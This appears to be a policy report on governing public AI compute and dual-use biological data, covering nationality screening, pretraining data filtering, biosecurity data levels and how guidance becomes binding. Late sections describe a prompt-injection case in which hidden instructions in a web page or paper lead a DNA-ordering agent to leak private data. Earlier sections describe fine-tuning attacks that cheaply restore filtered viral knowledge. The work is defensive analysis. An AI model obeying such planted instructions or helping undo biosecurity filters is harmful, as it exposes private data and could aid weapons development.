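The argument for treating some nationalities differently has four premises. Certain governments use people to obtain foreign technology. Their citizens are more likely than others to help, willingly or under pressure. Vetting cannot reliably identify which of them will help. A leak would do more harm than losing the work of the honest people excluded. If all four are true, a government should exclude everyone of those nationalities.

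There is good evidence that governments use people in this way. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while working with Chinese technology firms. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, counted 224 publicly reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States between 2000 and 2023. But nearly half involved hacking, which an intruder can do without applying for a visa or an account.

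Supporters can also argue that citizenship matters because it exposes people to pressure and incentives. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to assist state intelligence work, and the authorities can threaten relatives in China. Strider, a security firm, reported in 2022 that more than 150 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos later did research in China, some of it useful to the military. Most of them probably broke no law, so a background check would have found nothing wrong. This is the best evidence for a ban at the weapons laboratories, where knowledge a scientist gains legally can still help an adversary.

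Broader figures are harder to interpret. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours immigration, identified 1,485 people who spied in the United States between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 890 (60%) were foreign-born, several times the foreign-born share of the population. But the foreign-born include naturalised Americans, whom these rules do not cover, and the figures partly reflect where investigators looked. MIT Technology Review found that only about a quarter of 77 cases under the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign that ran from 2018 to 2022, included a charge under the main economic espionage law.

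Congress imposed an earlier ban in November 1999, after fears about nuclear secrets reaching China. It barred visitors from "sensitive" countries from the same three weapons laboratories. The ban ended the following October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Foreign Visits to U.S. Nuclear Labs to Resume* (2000). It would not have applied to the best-known suspect at the time, the Taiwan-born Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee, because he was an American citizen. Prosecutors dropped 58 of the 59 charges against him, and he pleaded guilty to mishandling information.

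Whether excluding researchers from a listed country does more good than harm depends on what they could leak. Suppose 10,000 of them apply for access and one in a thousand would pass secrets home. Excluding them all prevents 10 leaks and turns away 9,990 honest people, so it is justified only if a leak does more than 999 times as much harm as one researcher does good. If vetting already catches half the leakers, exclusion prevents only five more leaks, and the threshold rises to 1,998 times. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning could justify exclusion for nuclear weapons designs and not for a database of crop pests. The calculation also assumes that nobody else could do the honest researchers' work, so exclusion does less harm if a laboratory can easily find equally good Americans.

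### Foreign talent and recruitment

Excluding Chinese researchers everywhere would probably remove a large part of the AI field, and replacements would be hard to find. MacroPolo, a US think tank, studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among those working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, though first degrees are an imperfect guide to nationality.

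Restrictions may also discourage people they do not exclude. In 2023, Yu Xie and colleagues published a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying for them, and 61% of all respondents had thought about leaving the country. They also found that departures of Chinese-born scientists had risen by 75% since the China Initiative began. The initiative was a campaign of prosecutions, so its effects may have been stronger than those of a longer vetting questionnaire. The pandemic and China's growing research budgets probably contributed to the departures too.

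Other evidence suggests that the most successful AI researchers mostly stay in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2025 that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers working at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions. These researchers already had careers in the country, and many had probably obtained green cards, so their choices are weak evidence of where a 22-year-old in Beijing will apply.

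### A safety researcher from China

The student who wants to test AI models at Argonne is a hard case because the rules that slow her down could delay work that would help protect the country. She could publish a better method for detecting models' hidden abilities, which other developers could use without learning any secrets. But to develop the method she might need a model's weights or a list of prompts that defeat its safeguards, and either could help an attacker. Even though she means well, someone could get this material by putting pressure on her family or breaking into her laptop.

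At present she could study open models on her university's NAIRR allocation, which generally has no citizenship requirement. A Genesis project could employ her, but she would need clearance before using the department's systems. She could not take a graduate placement without a green card. She could not enter Livermore's restricted areas without a waiver, even for unclassified research. The ban changes little for classified work, because that normally requires a security clearance, which is reserved for US citizens.

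The case for excluding a foreign researcher is strong if she would work alongside weapons designers, since she might learn secrets and no later check could undo that, but weak if she would test a model that anyone can download. In intermediate cases, a laboratory could let her test a secret model inside an enclave without allowing her to copy the weights. Some risk would remain, but this would limit what she, or an American in the same role, could take if the vetting had misjudged them.

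## Safety conditions: requirements about what the resulting AI can do

Safety conditions aim to limit what approved users build on a public supercomputer, which vetting those users does not do. The conditions have taken four main forms: reviewing data before the public can train on it, testing models in exchange for access, favouring safety research when awarding computing time, and banning certain uses. The US government adopted the first two in executive orders and revoked both orders in 2025.

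### Security reviews of federal data

Once an agency publishes a dataset, anyone can train a model on it, including someone who wants to build a weapon. Section 4.7 of Executive Order 14110 (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023) set up a two-step process for finding the most dangerous data.

The Chief Data Officer Council, a group of the officials who manage agencies' data, had 270 days to write guidelines for security reviews. The reviews would look for data that could help someone develop nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapons, or AI that carries out cyberattacks on its own. Agencies then had 180 days to review every dataset in their official inventories and address the most serious weapons risks, including the risk that someone would train an AI system on the data. The section also told officials to consider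 the mosaic effect, in which data that is harmless alone could pose a risk when combined with other data.

The section told agencies to keep following the law on open government data and did not order them to withhold any particular data. It covered data that agencies hold themselves, such as NIH's public library of genetic sequences, but probably not the Protein Data Bank, which universities run with federal grants. Agencies had no way to recall copies that people had already downloaded.

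If the council took all the time it was allowed, it finished on 26 July 2024 and the reviews were due by 22 January 2025. President Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. Agencies do not appear to have published the results of any review, so it is unclear how many reviews they carried out or whether they withdrew any datasets because of section 4.7.

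### Testing in exchange for federal land

Executive Order 14141 of January 2025 required companies leasing federal land for large AI data centres to cooperate with the AI Safety Institute on evaluating models. According to the lease terms in the Federal Register, companies would also give the government access to their models for national-security purposes and plan how to offer spare computing time to start-ups on equal terms.

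Sites with enough electricity for a large data centre are scarce, so the government had something valuable to trade. But most AI data centres are on private land, and a company that disliked the evaluations could build there instead.

The offer lasted just over six months, and no company appears to have signed a lease under it. President Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025 in section 4 of the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. The new order still makes federal land available. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), three departments must authorise data centres on suitable sites. The order also lets agencies support large projects with loans, grants and tax incentives, but it requires no testing in return. It gives departments no reason to write an evaluation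 into an individual lease, though they could still do so.

Federal testing of the most advanced models is now voluntary. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a framework for developers to give the government early access to certain models, mainly to strengthen cybersecurity. A company can decline without losing land or computing time.

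### A preference for safety research

The National Science Foundation announced that NAIRR's first call for proposals, with a first deadline of 1 March 2024, would emphasise "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". This emphasis was meant to influence what users worked on, but the call attached no safety test to the models they would train.

The NAIRR Pilot instructions listed five kinds of research that would fit:

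- testing and validating AI systems;
- making models more accurate and reliable while controlling bias;
- making models easier to interpret and better at protecting privacy;
- making them harder to attack;
- checking that they follow society's values and obey safety guarantees.

Reviewers counted fit with this theme among their criteria.

The second item covers much ordinary machine-learning research, since most researchers want their models to be more accurate. An applicant could therefore satisfy the preference by describing existing work in slightly different terms. A preference also does not restrict what happens to a model after the project. A team could win computing time to study how to attack models and then publish a method that helps attackers.

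However, a preference can support research that companies have little reason to fund. British public compute has helped produce some of the best evidence on whether safety conditions work, including a study that used Isambard-AI to train more protein models than a university could easily have trained on its own machines.

### Banned uses and duties to publish

Limits on dangerous work appear most often in terms of use, and NLR's ban on designing weapons is one of the clearest. The main programmes' published conditions are further from being a rule about what a model may do.

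| Programme | Nearest thing to a limit on the model | Release of results |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR Pilot, United States | Applicants must declare restrictions such as export-controlled code | Results must be open and publishable |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | Users are responsible for export-control compliance in their outputs | Results must be freely available |
| AI Factories, EU | None among the main user obligations | Users file a final report and help to publicise their work |
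| IndiaAI Mission | None among the publicised rules on eligibility and price | None among those rules |

None of the four programmes appears to require developers to test a finished model for dangerous abilities. The American and British publication requirements could work against safety when a model is dual-use, and neither programme seems to have a standard procedure for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

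A ban on weapons work is also hard to enforce through monitoring. An operator can see from a user's files that she is training a protein model on toxins, but a researcher developing an antidote might have the same files. If the operator learns her purpose in some other way, the ban gives it grounds to stop her, but it can no longer do so once she takes the model elsewhere.

### What a model loses without dangerous data

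Section 4.7 relied on the assumption that a model cannot easily gain an ability if its developers cannot obtain the relevant data. The evidence on this is indirect, because nobody has tested it by hiding a dataset from everyone. Several groups have instead removed data from a model's training set and measured what the model lost. They then tried to restore the missing ability by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised dataset.

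O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program flagged any document with at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main collection. A milder version used a small AI model to check the documents flagged in the final stage of training and keep the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

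The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about dual-use biology, they did no better than guessing when they had to rate each answer separately. This format was a useful addition because the researchers found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-choice test.

To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, while safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred.

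Although ten thousand steps is a good result for a safeguard, it is only a small obstacle to a determined attacker. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) later estimated that one such attack needs about $50 of rented computing time. O'Brien's group argued that the data would be harder to get. They noted that an existing collection of biology texts and test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, along with its companion sets, even though it contains only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

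Another weakness of the filtered models was that they could use a passage containing the answer if the researchers gave them one. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics, helped with this. No combination of safeguards withstood both the passage and the fine-tuning.

### Biological models trained without viruses

The models that matter most to a protein start-up learn from biological sequences rather than text, and they need different safeguards from language models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that these biological models cannot assess a user's intentions or refuse a request as a chatbot can. Their developers have therefore relied on removing data from the training set.

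The developers of Evo 2, a model that works with DNA, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (which include animals, plants and fungi) from its training data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the missing viruses. Less than one hour on a single GPU was enough for it to model a related species held back from the fine-tuning data. The improvement carried over poorly to more distant relatives, and in one of two tests on them, fine-tuning made no significant difference.

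The group also measured how well Evo 2 predicted the effects of mutations in human viruses, using a correlation where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. About 29 GPU hours of fine-tuning raised the score from 0.03 to 0.16, close to that of a model trained without filtering out viruses. Both models' scores are low, so the experiment is better evidence of how quickly an attacker could undo the effect of the filtering than of how dangerous the result would be.

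Wei's group had no unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison. Maiwald's group, from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere, solved this problem by training its own protein models with and without viral proteins, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8% of the data), and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11%).

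Filtering hurt the larger models more, and almost entirely on viral proteins, as the researchers intended. On tests of mutations in those proteins, moving from the smallest model to the largest raised the correlation by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it, about 36% as much. On other proteins, the filtered model improved 99% as much as the unfiltered one. However, one family of viruses accounted for most of the loss on viral proteins, and the researchers could not be confident that filtering had hurt performance on the other families.

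Fine-tuning on the missing proteins brought the ability back. The most expensive case took at most 24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A leading GPU can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and the researchers assumed that it would achieve 34% of this speed. The time needed on one chip is then

24 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (0.34 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 71,000 seconds,

or about 20 hours. At $4 an hour, that costs just under $80. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token, training the model in the first place took about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the repair cost less than half a percent of the original computation. Britain's smallest standard award of public compute, 10,000 GPU hours, would cover it roughly 500 times.

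These figures leave out the cost of finding the data, which is small for viral proteins because most of the relevant sequences are already public. The repair also became more expensive as the models grew, so the safeguard might work better in much larger ones. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and their tests measure skill with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm.

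Other models may retain some of the abilities that filtering was meant to remove, even without fine-tuning. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes tests in which ESM3, a protein model whose developers had removed sensitive sequences, often reconstructed known hazardous proteins from partial information. This is less alarming than designing a new toxin, since the testers already had part of the answer. *ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests for DNA models, found that one model trained without viral sequences was still competitive at classifying viruses. It may have learned from the remains of ancient viruses in the DNA of other species.

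The experiments support withholding data more than filtering it. If a developer filters public data and then publishes the model's weights, an attacker who has the missing data can train the model on it for less than $100. An attacker without the data cannot do this. Maiwald's group also found that removing data on particular virus families mostly affected the model's performance on those families, so a government could restrict a narrow set of data without weakening models for everything else.

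### Graded security levels for biological data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting data about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what a model could learn from the data. Despite the similar name, these levels do not correspond to the safety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
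|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with activity logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How animal viruses cross between species or escape detection | Verified identity and a physical security key |
| BDL-3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of each use, in a secure environment |
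| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than known strains | Screening before access, with the strictest monitoring |

The higher levels mostly contain experimental measurements, such as how strongly a mutated virus binds to human cells. The proposal assumes that a model needs these measurements because nobody can reliably predict a virus's behaviour from its genetic sequence alone. It acknowledges, however, that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses reproduce. If such models keep improving, the levels would need to change, because BDL-1 data would become more dangerous than its place in the table suggests.

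Researchers would use the most sensitive data in a secure environment and could not take out the raw weights of a model trained on highly hazardous material. NIH applies a somewhat similar rule to models trained on human genomes, but for privacy reasons.

An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Lead researchers would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would check the classification. Section 4.7 asked agencies to sort through data they already had. The new proposal covers only data not yet produced, so sequences that are already public would stay public.

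### The open-science objection

Scientists share data so that others can check it, combine it and find uses that its creators missed. Restrictions delay this work even when a committee eventually approves access. NIH's committees can take months to consider a request for human genetic data, and some researchers have complained that decisions seem arbitrary or discourage unpopular lines of study. A biologist designing a vaccine needs much of the same data as someone designing a more dangerous virus, and far more people are designing vaccines.

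Bloomfield and colleagues accept much of this. They would leave most data open, guarantee a deadline for decisions and let scientists appeal to a neutral body. They would have Congress help pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories could afford to comply. They would also end restrictions for any pathogen causing a major outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives. They argue that controls on data could make it safer to publish models, because the models would be harder for an attacker to fine-tune.

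The filtering experiments give this reply some support. In Maiwald's study, the narrowest filter removed about one forty-second as much data as the broadest, but had nearly two-thirds of its effect on viral proteins in one of the larger models. This supports restricting only a small amount of data.

The promise to lift restrictions during outbreaks is harder to reconcile with the rest of the proposal. Lifting them is probably right for public health, but the data would stay public after the outbreak ended, and it would describe viruses already known to spread. A similar problem arises if one country publishes measurements that another restricts, because researchers in the second country have to wait for data that an attacker can download. The proposal acknowledges that the scheme needs other countries with major biology laboratories to adopt similar rules.

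The value of new restrictions also depends on how much sensitive data remains to be produced. If most of what an attacker needs is already online, new restrictions would still burden scientists but achieve little. Experiments that measure thousands of mutations at once are expensive and require skill, so future datasets may well add abilities that today's public data cannot provide, though nobody has measured how much they would add.

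### The protein start-up

Losing access to viral data would barely affect the start-up's enzyme work, judging by the results on non-viral proteins. Under the proposed levels, almost all the data the work needs would be BDL-0.

If the founders decided to design antibodies against a virus that infects humans, they would want measurements showing which mutations help the virus escape the immune system. Those data would be BDL-3 or BDL-4, so the founders would have to work in a secure environment and leave the model's weights there. They could still sell an antibody if its design passed the output check, so the rule would suit a company that sells medicines better than one that sells software.

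A testing condition would be harder to write because somebody would have to choose the test. The agency awarding the computing time could require the start-up to have its model evaluated before publishing the weights, but Maiwald and colleagues note that no benchmark yet connects a protein model's scores with the risk of biological harm. An evaluator could say that the model predicts viral mutations better than an earlier one, but not whether the improvement is large enough to matter for that risk.

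*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* suggests an earlier risk–benefit review, before training, for developers who could reasonably expect their model to have a dangerous ability or who plan to use sensitive biological data. The enzyme model would probably need no review, while the antibody model would. An allocation committee could add this review fairly easily, since it already reads a project description before training begins. Reviewing projects at that stage also avoids asking the founders to discard a model after they have used their whole allocation on it.

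A preference for safety research would help the start-up only if the company changed its plans. For example, it could propose to study how well protein models resist fine-tuning. However, the first NAIRR call was for projects with open results, and it referred researchers with commercial inventions to individual computing providers. A ban on weapons work would not affect the founders or their customers.

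### The Energy Department's open-weight models

The same four conditions apply differently when the government helps build the model itself. In August the Department of Energy (2026) launched an initiative to produce scientific models and publish their weights, and it names biology as one of the fields. The department is developing the first model, Genesis-Science-1, with the American company Arcee AI. The model's initial subjects include old scientific software, simulations, materials and energy systems, which raise fewer concerns about pathogens than biology does.

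The department can withhold data before training begins. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*, material from the department's laboratories will enter the project only after the department's release review. Outside contributors go through five stages of review: scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness of experts and evaluations, technical integration, and final selection. None of these stages is named for safety, though a reviewer could raise a dangerous dataset under "rights and handling". Graded levels like Bloomfield's would give reviewers a clearer rule.

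The department has the most control over testing but has promised the least about it. It is asking contributors for evaluations, and scientists will judge whether the model's work is sound, but these are mainly tests of usefulness. The announcements do not include a dangerous-capability test that a model must pass before the department publishes its weights. The department could add one without asking Congress or a court, because the decision is about releasing its own project.

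The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* describes safeguards for running the model. Approved tools will run in isolated environments, the system will record its actions, and people will approve decisions that involve safety or security. But anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without these safeguards. The page acknowledges that open weights do not remove the need for such controls, and it leaves each institution to design and enforce its own. A national laboratory will probably do this well, but someone who wants to misuse the model will not add controls.

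A licence ban on harmful uses would have the same weakness, although it might help the government act against a company that broke it openly. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) raises a related problem. Federal rules can govern government-funded research, but it is less clear what happens when private scientists combine a federal model with their own laboratory work. As of December 2025, the White House had not yet replaced the policy on dangerous biological research that it had withdrawn earlier that year.

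If the department later trains a biology model, it may be able to publish a version without dangerous knowledge and keep a complete version for trusted users. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that confines this knowledge to a small group of weights during training, so that a developer can remove those weights before release. Researchers have tried this on language models with up to 5 billion weights. Attackers could still fine-tune the public version, so the department would also have to keep the most sensitive training data away from them.

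## Guidance on safe development and when it becomes binding

Agencies in the United States, Britain and Europe publish guidance for institutions that have to design their own controls for an AI model. It explains how to assess what a model could do, protect its training data and keep AI agents from causing damage. This guidance becomes binding only when a law, contract or award term adopts it. Governments have already made guidance on computer security and orders of synthetic DNA binding in this way, but the newer guidance on AI models is still mostly optional.

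### What the main documents tell developers to do

The broadest document is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST, the US standards agency, published in January 2023. Organisations that follow it keep an inventory of their AI systems, document each system's knowledge limits and prepare a way to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. NIST sets no limit on acceptable risk, so two companies can both follow the framework and accept very different risks. NIST is now revising the framework under the White House's AI Action Plan. The Department of Energy's *AI Security and Safety*, a web page for Genesis Mission teams, advises scientists to look for a newer version before relying on the 2023 text.

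NIST adds detail through profiles, which adapt the framework to one technology or industry. It finished the profile for generative AI in July 2024, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). The profile covers twelve risks, including help with building weapons, and suggests that developers set minimum standards in advance and use them to decide whether to release a model. The profile for critical infrastructure is so far only a concept note, published in April 2026 (Sheh and Stanley, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*). NIST also has a preliminary draft, from December 2025, of a Cyber AI Profile that extends its separate cybersecurity framework to AI. Its advice includes updating staff training to cover phishing messages that use deepfakes, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy.

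The U.S. AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that has since been renamed, addresses misuse of the most powerful models in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). It advises developers to list, before training, who might misuse the model, what steps those people would have to complete and how much the model would help with each. If a model would be safe only while its weights stayed secret, the developer should build it only after dealing adequately with the risk of theft. Before release, testers should try to defeat the model's safeguards, with at least as much information as a real attacker would have. The institute also advises computing providers to protect the weights on their machines, which is equally sensible for a public supercomputer.

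This guidance has never become final. The second draft opened for comment on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump revoked the executive order that the draft cites as part of its basis. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, in its entry *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, records that the consultation closed that March and lists no later step.

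The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with other American agencies and their counterparts in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. An attacker who can alter a model's training data can alter the model, so the agencies advise keeping a signed log of where data came from and of every later change. They also recommend cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone edits it. If the protein start-up downloads a dataset and its hash matches the one the repository published, the start-up can be confident that nobody tampered with the file on the way. The agencies add that an AI system's output should generally get the same protection as its input, which resembles NIH's rule on models trained on human genomes.

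The NSA's guidance is still at version 1.0, from May 2025. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, only "encouraged" defence contractors, federal agencies and infrastructure operators to review it (*New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025), and a six-person biology company could easily miss it.

Britain published a voluntary code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification that April and a full European standard in December. The standard also builds on earlier guidelines from British and American cyber agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets out 13 principles covering a system's life from design to disposal. Developers "shall" record where they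 got public training data, publish hashes for any model components they share and keep non-public training data in separate development environments. They "should" use independent security testers.

The standard uses "shall" for what a developer must do to claim that it meets the standard, so a company that never makes the claim can ignore these requirements. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting standards, but that deadline did not apply to developers. ETSI did not design the standard for academics whose systems will never be used outside the laboratory, which exempts many users of public supercomputers. However, a university group that publishes its model's weights cannot be sure that nobody will deploy them.

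The Energy Department's web page is the most practical of these documents. It lists nine questions for teams to answer before connecting an AI system to data or tools, followed by twelve "minimum rules". One question concerns systems that can read private data, take in outside material such as web pages, and send messages. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that make such a system send out the private data. The department advises teams to remove one of the three abilities, or to put an enforced control or a person in between. It also warns that telling an agent never to delete files is not a real safeguard, because the computer itself has to block the command. It says teams should be able to stop an agent even if it ignores instructions, for example by cancelling its password.

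The department presents the page as a starting point that does not replace an institution's own requirements, despite the phrase "minimum rules". The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a formal policy for the department's own use of the technology, sets requirements as well as principles.

### How advice becomes an obligation

The change from advice to obligation usually takes four steps:

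1. An agency publishes guidance that anyone may ignore.
2. Somebody who controls money, data or legal protection writes the name of the guidance into the terms for getting it.
3. The developer accepts those terms, by signing an agreement or by taking the money.
4. The developer declares that it complies, and may later face an audit. If it has broken the terms, it can lose its access or its funding.

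Guidance can become binding through several kinds of document. NIH imposed the security standard NIST SP 800-171 through its terms for data users, and the Defense Department imposes it through a clause in its purchasing contracts. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had not met cybersecurity requirements in 15 contracts and subcontracts with the Defense Department and NASA. The government also alleged that the university had misstated when it would fix the gaps. The settlement did not establish that the university was liable, but signing a false declaration can lead to a penalty on top of the lost contract.

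Legislators can also reward developers for following guidance without requiring them to follow it. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation has a defence if it substantially follows NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework. In the EU, a company that follows certain technical standards can be legally presumed to comply with the AI Act. This presumption applies only once the European Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal, so adoption by ETSI alone is not enough.

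Guidance can have some force even if no contract clause names it. The consultancy KPMG (2026) suggests that regulators may use the Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark to judge whether a company took proper care. A court could do the same in a negligence case. This binds the company less strongly than a contract would, because the company can argue that another method was just as good.

### From voluntary DNA screening to an award term

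Many companies make DNA to order, and a customer could try to buy the genes of a dangerous virus. In 2010 the US health department issued voluntary guidance asking suppliers to compare orders with known pathogens and check who was buying. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 directed the White House science office to write a new screening framework, and directed agencies that fund life sciences to require the researchers they fund to buy from suppliers that follow it. The science office published the framework in April 2024. Suppliers could still ignore it, but they would lose customers with federal funding.

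The resulting clause is item 12 in the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), the March call for research proposals. For life-sciences projects that use synthetic DNA or RNA, researchers must buy the material, or any machine that makes it, from a supplier that attests to following the 2024 framework. The supplier can post its statement on a public website or send it to the people managing the award.

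Under Item 4, the recipient becomes bound when it requests its first payment. Item 35 lets the department check compliance, for example by visiting the site and reviewing reports. If the department finds a breach, it can withhold money or end the award.

The clause has outlasted the order that led to it. President Trump revoked the order and, a few months later, in May 2025, told officials to revise or replace the screening framework. Ten months after that, the Energy Department still named the 2024 version. This helps safety if the old framework was sound, but it also shows that an award term can keep recipients bound to a particular document while policy changes.

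The clause does not bind everyone on a project in the same way. The call's administrative provisions do not apply to the Energy Department's national laboratories, which work under their own contracts. They might not apply to members of the Genesis Mission Consortium either, because the department funds members through a more flexible agreement. A university and a company could therefore order the same DNA for the same experiment under different terms.

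### The protein start-up under the Energy Department's guidance

Suppose the start-up joins a small Genesis team and builds an AI agent to speed up its enzyme work. The agent reads scientific papers online, studies the start-up's private measurements, proposes new enzymes and orders the DNA needed to make them. The table shows what the founders would have to do under the call for proposals and the web page.

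| Step | Status | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Buy DNA from a supplier that attests to screening | Required, if the award includes the clause | The department, through reports and visits |
| Plan how to share data, software and models | Required before the award is final | The department, during negotiations |
| Keep restricted data out of AI services not approved for it | Required where a law or data agreement applies, otherwise advised | The data's owner or the institution |
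| Have a person approve each DNA order | Advised | Nobody outside the team |
| Test whether hidden instructions can take over the agent | Advised | Nobody outside the team |
| Test whether the protein model could help design a toxin | Not among the twelve rules | Nobody |

The agent has all three abilities the department warns about, since it reads private data, takes in web pages and contacts suppliers. A malicious paper could instruct it to paste the company's measurements into an order form. The founders could prevent this by having an employee approve every order on a screen that shows the exact sequence and the supplier. The department warns against relying on an approval button that hides these details, and warns that people who face constant requests will stop reading them. If the company places hundreds of orders a week, it would do better to limit the agent to one approved supplier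 and a fixed order form.

A partner university might turn some of the advice into its own rules, and the founders might record their tests on an "agent card", a standard description that the Department of Energy provides for sharing agents. But the web page does not provide for inspections or penalties.

The sharing plan creates the same pressure to publish as the terms of NAIRR and Isambard-AI. The plan must list which software, data and models the team will make open-source, and a team that departs from the usual open-source terms must give a specific justification. A credible danger of misuse ought to qualify, but the founders would need to know what their model can do to show that danger, and the twelve rules do not require them to find out.

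Other guidance gives them little more help. The AI Safety Institute's draft covers general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights and excludes smaller specialised ones. It mentions protein design models as an important possible source of risk but says that they typically need other kinds of measurement. NIST's generative AI profile also warns about biological design tools but doesn't prescribe a test for them. The European standard would apply once the company sold its model, but it mainly deals with protecting AI systems from attackers, not with the harm those systems could do to other people. The founders could therefore follow the department's rules and the European standard carefully and still publish a model without anyone having measured its most serious risk.

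### Whether developers follow voluntary guidance

There is little evidence on how closely developers follow these documents, because most are recent and a developer can adopt only part of one without telling anybody. Studies of similar promises and guidance suggest that many developers follow the advice only in part.

In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues examined 16 AI companies that had made voluntary commitments to the White House, and scored them on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, while the average was just over half. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company may have good security and sensible reasons not to describe it, so the low figure for weights does not prove that security was poor, but it does mean that outsiders could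 not tell whether the companies had kept their promise.

Ordinary businesses appear to do less than the leading developers. In a survey the British government published in 2024, nearly half of the businesses using or planning to use AI had no security practices specific to it. The survey came before the British code, so it shows the problem the code was meant to solve, not the code's effect. Some of these firms may have had general security measures that adequately covered their AI systems.

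The screening of DNA orders gives more direct evidence of whether voluntary guidance works. An industry group whose members promise to screen their orders says that they account for about 80% of the world's capacity, so the guidance persuaded many large suppliers. But when researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus in an authorised test, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. This doesn't show that all 36 ignored the guidance, since some probably used screening software that the disguise defeated, and the fragments were legal to sell.

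### Whether guidance should stay voluntary

The main argument for voluntary guidance is that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that a model's results on one task may not predict its results on another, and that methods for judging safeguards are still immature. If a law had required a particular test in 2024, developers might still be running it after researchers had found a better one. NIST can revise advice more easily than a legislature can amend a statute. Voluntary guidance also lets a small company concentrate on the risks it actually has. If a start-up's employees must document an agent for a harmless enzyme, they have less time for an antibody project, where mistakes would matter more.

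The argument against relying on voluntary guidance is that the developer pays for precautions while other people bear much of the harm. A careful company may release its model months after a careless competitor, and customers may not notice the difference in safety. Voluntary guidance then has the least influence on the developers who most need it. Revising the guidance more often will not fix this, because those developers can ignore the new version too.

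The case for binding rules is stronger when compliance is easy to check. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a hash or bought from an approved supplier, so these steps would work well as award terms. ETSI has made this easier by separating requirements from recommendations and publishing a companion guide to assessing whether a system meets the standard. It is much harder to check whether a developer thought seriously about who might misuse its model. If every applicant for computing time had to submit a threat assessment, many would probably submit essentially the same document.

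Even a clear requirement may check the wrong thing. The Energy Department's DNA clause requires a statement from the supplier, which is easy to verify but does not show that the supplier's screening works. The department would have to place disguised test orders, as the MIT researchers did, to find that out.

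## How newer directives relate to earlier safety policy

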